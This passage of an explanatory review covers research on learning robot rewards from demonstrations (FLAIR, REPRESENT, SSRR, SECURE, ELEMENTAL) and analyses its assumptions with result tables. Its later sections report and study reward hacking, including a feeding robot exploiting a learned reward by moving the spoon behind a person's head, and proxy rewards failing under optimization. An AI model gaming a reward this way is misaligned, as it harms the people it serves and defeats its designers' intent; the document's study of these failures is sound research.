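| Bipedal Walker | −30,637 | −74,166 | −7,064 | 3.3 |

FLAIR did best on all three, although its lead over AIRL on Lunar Lander was not statistically significant. The returns are low partly because the researchers let attempts continue after a failure, which allows penalties to accumulate. Even so, a successful landing earns 100 points, so an average of −6,347 means FLAIR's policies still failed badly in at least some attempts.

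The task reward was also much less accurate on the harder tasks. Its correlation with the ground truth was 0.953 on the pendulum, but 0.614 on Lunar Lander and 0.582 on Bipedal Walker. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for only about 36% of the variation in true returns. MSRD, despite its near-perfect score on the pendulum, did worse on both harder tasks (0.586 and 0.401), as did AIRL (0.502 and 0.281).

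Mixtures let FLAIR model a pendulum demonstration as well as AIRL with 77% fewer episodes, and as well as MSRD with 79% fewer.

The researchers made 100 demonstrations per task, from five base policies and 95 random mixtures of them, to see how the library grows. Five strategies would have been enough. FLAIR created 17 on the pendulum, 10 on Lunar Lander and 6 on Bipedal Walker, which is far fewer than 100 but more than necessary. One possible reason for the extra strategies is that FLAIR treats a mixture as new if it arrives before the base policies it combines, and doesn't reconsider it later. Chen and colleagues suggest letting later policies explain earlier demonstrations.

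### Twenty-eight table tennis players

For a test with people, one participant first demonstrated a push, a slice, a topspin and a lob, and the researchers trained a policy for each. They then made 20 mixtures of these four policies. Another 28 participants each demonstrated their favourite stroke five times, and FLAIR picked the mixture closest to each person's stroke. The participants came back to watch the robot and rate it, without a fixed order that would reveal which policy was which:

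| Policy | Task score (16–80) | Style score (24–120) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest mixture | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Least similar mixture | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |

The closest mixture scored significantly higher than both alternatives on both scales. One participant said it "performs my strategy even better than I did".

The comparison with training from scratch was uneven because the researchers trained the four base policies until they converged, but allowed only 20 practice episodes for each policy trained from scratch. Several participants called the policies trained from scratch "jerky" or "noisy". The study also didn't test reward learning. The researchers trained the base policies by copying the demonstrations and correcting the robot when it drifted from them, and AIRL produced nothing usable in 20 episodes. The ratings therefore support using policy mixtures to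 match someone's style, but they are not evidence that FLAIR can infer the goal of a real task.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge two limitations of FLAIR. If the first demonstrations don't represent the full range of strategies, they bias the task reward and leave FLAIR with too narrow a library. For example, if a robot's first few users all lean left, its task reward would initially favor leaning left. The learned rewards also keep changing during training, so FLAIR can lose what it learned earlier. In the 100-demonstration test, the task reward's correlation declined slightly as demonstrations accumulated.

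### Recorded demonstrations only

FLAIR requires practice runs, which are impossible on Mars. In 2023, *DROID*, by Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues, extended the idea to recorded data by splitting both the policy and the reward into a shared part and an individual part. They trained it on routes that 37 NASA planners had drawn for the Curiosity rover. On terrain outside the training data, DROID's routes ended 90% closer to the goal than those of the best alternative.

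DROID again needs strategy labels, and the researchers treated each planner as a separate strategy. Their own analysis found significant differences in only seven of the 666 pairs of planners, but it could easily have missed some because there were only two to five routes per planner.

### Style or error?

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) object in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that MSRD and FLAIR ignore the quality of demonstrations and assume all are optimal. They also count SSRR among the methods that need "explicit knowledge of environment dynamics".

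The objection to MSRD and FLAIR is fair, since the MSRD paper states the assumption of near-optimality. The objection to SSRR goes too far, because SSRR doesn't need the equations that govern the environment. It does need to run noisy policies in that environment, so it can't be used for tasks where only recordings exist.

Beliaev and Pedarsani's own method, IRLEED, looks a lot like MSRD. It models each person's reward as $r + \epsilon_i$, a true reward plus an individual deviation, and penalizes the deviation. But MSRD keeps the individual part as a style that the robot should be able to reproduce, while IRLEED discards it as an error. Both methods could arrive at the same numbers for the left-leaner and the right-leaner, and the recordings wouldn't show which interpretation is right.

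IRLEED also estimates how consistently each person acts on their own reward. It multiplies the return in the maximum-entropy formula by a number $\beta_i$. Someone with $\beta = 0.5$ would be 2.7 times as likely to choose the careful coffee run as the hasty one, instead of 7.4 times. People with a higher $\beta$ have more influence on the estimate of the true reward.

In small grid worlds, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those of ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. On Lunar Lander, with data from inconsistent, biased simulated demonstrators, it reached 1.34 times the best demonstrator's return, compared with 0.81 for the method it builds on. But Beliaev and Pedarsani can't guarantee that it finds the true reward, because other rewards fit the data equally well. An error shared by all the demonstrators would still end up in the learned reward $r$.

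### Style and quality together: REPRESENT

Chen's group soon published a method for learning from demonstrators who differ in style and are all poor at the task. In *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025) write that they know of no earlier work on both problems together, although IRLEED addresses both. They don't compare their method with IRLEED.

Their method, REPRESENT, combines SSRR and MSRD. It fits a separate noise-performance curve for each strategy, as SSRR does with Noisy-AIRL. It then trains the task reward and all the strategy rewards together, using SSRR's loss with the sum $R^{(0)} + \tilde{R}^{(i)}$ in place of a single reward.

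The full loss adds FLAIR's between-class rule and MSRD's penalty on the strategy rewards. The paper's formula omits FLAIR's mixture weight. Taken literally, it would make each strategy reward score the other strategies' demonstrations as highly as its own. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes the opposite.

Xue and colleagues tested REPRESENT on Hopper, HalfCheetah and a double pendulum, which has two poles joined end to end. Simulated agents whose training had stopped early demonstrated two strategies for each task. REPRESENT's task reward had correlations of 0.949, 0.929 and 0.999 with the ground truth. SSRR, trained on both strategies at once, had correlations of 0.578, 0.821 and −0.269.

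Much of this gain comes from keeping the strategies apart. When SSRR learned from one strategy at a time, its correlations on Hopper and HalfCheetah were all between 0.91 and 0.94, close to REPRESENT's. The policies differed more. These are their true returns:

| Task | Average demonstration | REPRESENT, task reward only | REPRESENT, strategies 1 and 2 | SSRR, strategies 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
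| Hopper | 1,393 | 1,692 | 1,316 and 2,893 | 1,188 and 1,563 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,208 | 3,540 | 3,930 and 3,861 | −256 and 2,014 |
| Double pendulum | 1,040 | 9,351 | 9,351 and 9,350 | 9,290 and 9,315 |

REPRESENT outperformed the demonstrations in every test. SSRR's reward for the first HalfCheetah strategy had a correlation of 0.913, but the policy trained on it had a return of −256, so a high correlation again did not guarantee a good policy.

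The Hopper results leave it unclear whether the method fully separates the task from style. A policy trained on the task reward alone earned 1,692, but adding the second strategy's reward raised this to 2,893. If the task reward held the whole goal, adding a style should not help so much. Either part of the goal ended up in the strategy reward, or the combined reward was easier to train on. Removing the penalty on the strategy rewards also raised the task-reward policy's score to 1,785, though it made both strategy policies worse. This is only one small comparison, but it is evidence against the idea that the penalty improves the task reward.

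In the one test with human demonstrations, experimenters used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot arm to push a kettle onto a burner by the kettle's body or handle. The return measures how far the kettle is from its goal, so scores closer to zero are better. The demonstrations scored −123 and −174, and the task-reward policy scored −106. The strategy policies scored −122 and −169, barely better than the demonstrations they learned from.

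Xue and colleagues have not yet tried REPRESENT on a physical robot. The method also needs a strategy label for every demonstration. The earlier FLAIR infers these labels, and they suggest doing the same for REPRESENT.

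## Whether the learned reward is what the person wanted

*Value specification* is the problem of giving a machine an objective that matches what people want. In a simulated task, researchers can check a learned reward against the true reward, but someone teaching a robot at home can only show it what to do and see whether they like the result.

Chen wants this kind of teaching to work for ordinary users. In the SSRR paper, Chen and colleagues contrast robots that learn from the people who use them with robots that an "army of expert consultants" must now program for each application. In *ELEMENTAL* (2025), Chen, Moorman and Gombolay aim to align robots better with "user intentions". In their impact statement, they warn that unrepresentative demonstrations could bias a robot, that the language model they use could hallucinate, and that others could apply the method to surveillance or military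 purposes. They recommend human oversight, bias audits and ethical guidelines.

SSRR has an especially hard version of the problem, because it tries to learn what people want from demonstrations in which they do it badly. It relies on four premises:

1. The person has a stable reward in mind.
2. Random noise makes the behaviour worse by that reward.
3. A reward fitted to the poor demonstrations is accurate enough to trace the decline.
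4. A learned reward that correlates with the true one yields a good policy.

### Does the person have a stable reward?

In SSRR's simulations, the demonstrators were agents training on a fixed reward, so there was a stable reward to find. People's values are less stable. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite research in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values.

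Their main result is that behaviour alone doesn't determine even a stable reward. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. This holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly. Watching the person in more kitchens could rule out the window as the goal of carrying coffee, but it doesn't necessarily show which reward and planner produced the behaviour.

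Perhaps the simplest explanation is the right one? Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward. In any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations come close to the minimum:

- The person wants nothing and follows $\pi$ anyway.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
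- The person gets −1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Every sensible explanation of a person's behavior has an equally simple opposite, in which the person wants the reverse and chooses the actions that serve that goal worst. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a proof, that sensible explanations are more complex than some absurd ones. They conclude that inferring a reward requires "normative assumptions" about people's goals or rationality, which observation cannot supply.

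SSRR makes such an assumption by treating noise as harmful. This rules out the person who wants nothing, because their return would stay at zero, and the reversed rewards, because noise would increase their returns. But it doesn't rule out a reward of 1 for doing whatever the demonstrator does. With four possible actions, a noisy copy of the demonstrator would earn $1 - 0.75\eta$ per step, which falls steadily as noise increases. AIRL's reward is similar in the ideal case, since it is the log probability of the demonstrator's action.

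SSRR's policies far outperformed the demonstrations in the simulations, so it probably learned to reward something more general, such as forward speed. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore implies that SSRR's success depends on assumptions the demonstrations can't confirm, not that SSRR must fail.

People also mix up what they want with their ideas about how to get it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which even slight confusion of the two makes the optimized behaviour perform badly. Someone might hold a mug close to their chest because they think it prevents spills. Random actions disrupt both the grip and the delivery, so SSRR could learn to reward the grip for its own sake. If the robot receives that reward every second, it may earn the most by holding the mug forever.

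### Which mistakes does noise reveal?

Chen and colleagues measured their noise-performance curves on policies they had already trained to a high level, where random actions have little chance of helping. In the master's thesis, Chen argues that rankings of this kind are "mostly true" for poor demonstrations. This is plausible when the demonstrator is clumsy, since someone who stumbles less usually does better.

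Consistent errors, like the detour past the window, are different because noise can lower the score under both the right reward and a mistaken one, so the decline doesn't show which reward is right. Suppose delivering the mug earns 10 points, and the demonstrator always knocks over a vase on the way, which loses 3. Copying this behaviour without noise scores 7. Suppose that with 30% noise, the robot delivers the mug 80% of the time and hits the vase 50% of the time, for an average of 8 − 1.5 = 6.5. Noise has made the behaviour worse, as SSRR assumes. But under a mistaken reward that adds 3 points for hitting the vase, the score also falls, from 13 to 9.5.

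The premise that noise worsens performance can fail when the demonstrator has the wrong goal. If the demonstrator takes the mug to the wrong table, a policy that copies the demonstrations without noise never reaches the right one, while a noisy copy occasionally gets there by accident. Adding noise then raises the true return but lowers the reward fitted to the demonstrations.

Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that lists five sources of poor demonstrations: unnecessary actions, incorrect actions, unmotivated actions, too narrow a range of situations, and a wrong intention. They didn't test these separately, and their simulated demonstrators were unskilled but were training on the right goal.

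### Can a flawed reward trace the decline?

SSRR's fitted curve averages out random errors in the first reward, but not errors that change with the noise level. In the vase example, the true return falls by 7% and the mistaken return by 27%, and a sigmoid can fit either decline.

Chen's thesis gives some idea of how much the final policy depends on the first stage, OP-AIRL. On Hopper, OP-AIRL alone produced a policy with an average return of 2,521, and adding SSRR raised this only to 2,611. On HalfCheetah, adding SSRR raised the average from a weak 270 to 1,286. Chen left open how large the first reward's error can be before the curve fitting fails.

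### Does a high correlation mean a good policy?

The thesis also gives an example of how a high correlation can mean little. In the standard version of Hopper, an attempt ends when the robot falls, and the robot has to keep hopping to stay upright, so longer attempts also cover more ground. A reward of +1 for every step therefore has a correlation of 0.997 with the true return, although it contains no information about hopping.

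This constant reward would still train a good policy in standard Hopper. But if every attempt instead lasted 1,000 steps, a robot lying on the floor would earn 1,000 points, the same as one that hopped the whole way.

This is why Chen modified Hopper so that attempts continue after a fall. The SSRR paper also makes this change to Ant, for all methods and in both training and evaluation. SSRR's correlations on those tasks are therefore much more informative, because a learned reward can no longer get a high correlation by counting steps.

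A correlation still depends on the trajectories used to calculate it. Chen and colleagues saved an agent every 1,000 steps while it trained on the true reward, then tested the learned reward on one trajectory from each saved agent. These trajectories ranged from poor to good, so the test covered more than the demonstrations' level of skill. But an agent trained on the *learned* reward may discover behaviour that none of these trajectories contain.

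Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider a reward that correlates with the true one on the states and actions of some base policy. They define *reward hacking* as when optimizing that reward produces a policy that does worse than the base policy by the true reward. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes when cars drive as people normally do, but the correlation breaks down when a policy optimizes speed. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model on human feedback.

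Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a suitable penalty for moving away from the base policy guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty. SSRR has no such penalty. Adding one would involve a trade-off, because its policies have to move well away from poor demonstrations to outperform them.

The closest test of SSRR's fourth premise comes from Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated trajectories by adding noise to a policy, as D-REX does, but they used an expert policy and ranked the trajectories by their true returns. Poor demonstrations and wrong rankings therefore can't explain their results. They trained rewards on 52,326 ranked pairs, checked them on new pairs, and then trained policies:

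| Simulated task | Pairs ranked correctly | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failing policies scored higher under the learned rewards than the successful ones did, so the fault was in the rewards, not the policy training. In the feeding task, most training trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The learned reward was higher when the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's was smaller. This difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

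SSRR's numerical targets carry more information than the pairwise rankings Tien and colleagues used, but they can't show that a spoon behind the head is bad if no trajectory puts it there. SSRR could therefore fail in the same way, although its policies' high true returns show that it avoided anything this severe in the three tasks it was tested on.

Penalties don't always fix the problem either. When Tien and colleagues penalized the policy for leaving the training data, it exploited the combined objective and did even worse. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results with a penalty based on how often the policy visits each state and action.

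McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that researchers often judge a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it, although the same reward may fail to train a new policy. SSRR does well if judged by whether its reward can train a new policy, because it learns its final reward first and then trains a policy on it.

### Showing the robot what is unsafe

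A demonstration shows what to do but not what to avoid. In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues let people show both. Their method, SECURE, learns a safety boundary from examples of safe and "near-dangerous" states, so nobody has to demonstrate a collision. For instance, a user can teach a coffee-serving robot by moving an arm uncomfortably close to it while it stands still.

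The boundary is a function $h(s)$ that should be positive in safe states and negative in near-dangerous ones. A neural network learns it by minimizing

$$L = \sum_{s \in \text{safe}} \max(-h(s), 0) + \sum_{s \in \text{near-dangerous}} \max(h(s), 0)$$

It isn't enough to check that the next state is safe, because a fast car can be in a safe state and already unable to stop. SECURE therefore also limits how quickly $h$ may fall:

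$$\frac{h(s') - h(s)}{\Delta t} + \alpha(h(s)) \geq 0$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. If $\alpha(h)=h$, a robot at $h=2$ may lose at most 2 units of safety per second, and one at $h=0.1$ at most 0.1, so the robot has to approach the boundary more and more slowly.

At each step, SECURE samples several actions from a policy trained on the demonstrations and discards those that break this rule. If enough remain, it averages them so that the robot still pursues the task. If the average is unsafe, it picks the safe action closest to that average. If too few safe actions remain, it searches more widely.

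Yang and colleagues compared SECURE with copying the demonstrations and with AIRL. Each cell shows the rate of success, followed by the rate of dangerous cases:

| Task | Copying | AIRL | SECURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving among 16 randomly moving cars (simulated) | 17.9% / 65.7% | 46.8% / 75.4% | 49.2% / 4.2% |
| Pushing a block without toppling it (simulated) | 22.7% / 72.3% | 52.9% / 31.3% | 96.6% / 0% |
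| Cutting food near a person's arm (real robot, 10 attempts) | 70% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 90% / 0% |

The safety gains are large, although neither baseline received the examples of danger. Yang and colleagues claim only empirical safety, not a guarantee. Georgia Tech's announcement of Chen's defence overstates the result when it describes the method as stopping a robot "from ever taking unsafe actions", as the 4.2% in the driving task shows.

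They also report strong performance with up to 50% of the safety labels flipped. This result is hard to interpret because, if a random half of all the labels are wrong, the labels contain no information about which states are safe.

In a user study, twelve people taught a robot to serve coffee while they reached for a book. They gave the highest ratings to the version that combined a policy trained on everyone's demonstrations with a safety boundary trained on the user's own examples. One participant described the result as "exactly how I defined my comfort zone". The differences between the four versions were not statistically significant, and all four used SECURE, so the study doesn't show how much the safety boundary improved the ratings.

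SECURE mainly relaxes the fourth premise. The learned reward may still be wrong, but the robot can do less damage when optimizing it. For example, the boundary could stop a robot from tilting a mug too far, but not from taking it to the wrong table. SECURE needs a model of how actions change the state. It also assumes that every state in the task demonstrations is safe, so if the demonstrator always brushes against a hot stove, SECURE would treat that as safe.

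### Choosing what the reward can depend on

Tien and colleagues found that the itch-scratching robot improved dramatically when they gave the reward model an explicit signal for whether it had scratched the itch. ELEMENTAL automates this kind of help by having a vision-language model, which processes both text and images, propose what the reward should measure:

1. **Propose features.** The model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives the simulator's code, a description of the task and images of a demonstration. It writes a program that computes a list of features $\phi(s)$, such as the mug's tilt or its distance from the table.
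2. **Fit the weights.** IRL learns a reward $R(s) = \theta^\top \phi(s)$, where $\theta$ contains one weight per feature. It repeatedly trains a policy and adjusts each weight by the difference between the feature's total in the demonstrations and in the policy's own runs. If the demonstrations total 20 degrees of tilt and the policy's runs total 50, the weight on tilt goes down.
3. **Revise the features.** The language model receives both sets of totals and rewrites the features to account for the differences. Then the fitting starts again.

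Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL on nine simulated robot tasks. The main baseline was EUREKA, in which a language model writes the whole reward from a text description. The table shows each method's score, with the correlation between its learned reward and the true one in brackets. The last column gives the score of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | EUREKA | ELEMENTAL | True reward |
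|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 215.91 (0.77) | 233.92 (0.99) | 260.14 |
| Ball Balance | 454.18 (−0.53) | 464.40 (0.85) | 461.90 |
| Quadcopter | −0.22 (0.96) | −0.30 (0.89) | −0.27 |
| Franka Cabinet | 0.21 (0.93) | 0.36 (0.98) | 0.40 |
| Ant | 6.88 (1.00) | 8.49 (1.00) | 7.00 |
| Humanoid | 3.78 (0.59) | 4.70 (0.98) | 5.07 |
| Anymal | −4.24 (−0.86) | −0.83 (0.97) | −0.03 |
| Allegro Hand | 11.12 (0.34) | 22.97 (0.58) | 23.70 |
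| Shadow Hand | 0.00 (0.00) | 2.71 (0.31) | 0.15 |

ELEMENTAL won on eight tasks, with an average improvement of 42.3%. That average counts Shadow Hand as a 100% improvement because EUREKA never produced working code for it, and it falls to about 35% without Shadow Hand. All scores are the best of three runs. Ordinary IRL without the proposed features did far worse on every task, scoring 162 on Ball Balance and 0.88 on Ant.

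The table also shows that a good score doesn't require a high correlation. EUREKA's reward for Ball Balance had a correlation of −0.53, yet its score was close to that of the true reward.

To check whether GPT-4o had memorized rewards for these well-known tasks, Chen and colleagues tested three altered versions of Ant, with the order of its inputs reversed, gravity roughly halved, or the goal changed to running backwards. They report 41.3% better generalization than EUREKA, an average that includes the original task. On the three new versions alone, the improvement was about 47%.

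Without feature revision, the cabinet score fell from 0.36 to zero and the Allegro Hand score from 22.97 to 0.02. It is less clear how much the images helped, because replacing them with images of unrelated behaviour, such as a falling robot, lowered most scores but raised Cartpole's from 233.92 to 269.46.

ELEMENTAL helps with reward ambiguity and the fourth premise, because a reward built from sensible features has fewer accidental patterns to exploit. But its scores come from policies trained alongside the reward, the practice McKinney and colleagues warn about.

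The method still needs good demonstrations, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They tested it with five per task from trained policies, so the test did not involve any person's intentions. If someone demonstrated the task by taking the mug to the wrong table, the language model could still correctly propose "distance from the right table" as a feature. But because the demonstrations would end far from that table, the fitting step would reward the robot for staying away from it.

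A user who noticed this could correct the robot, as the fourth project in Chen's doctoral thesis allows. But the revision loop in the ELEMENTAL paper runs without a person, and Chen and colleagues leave user feedback to future work.
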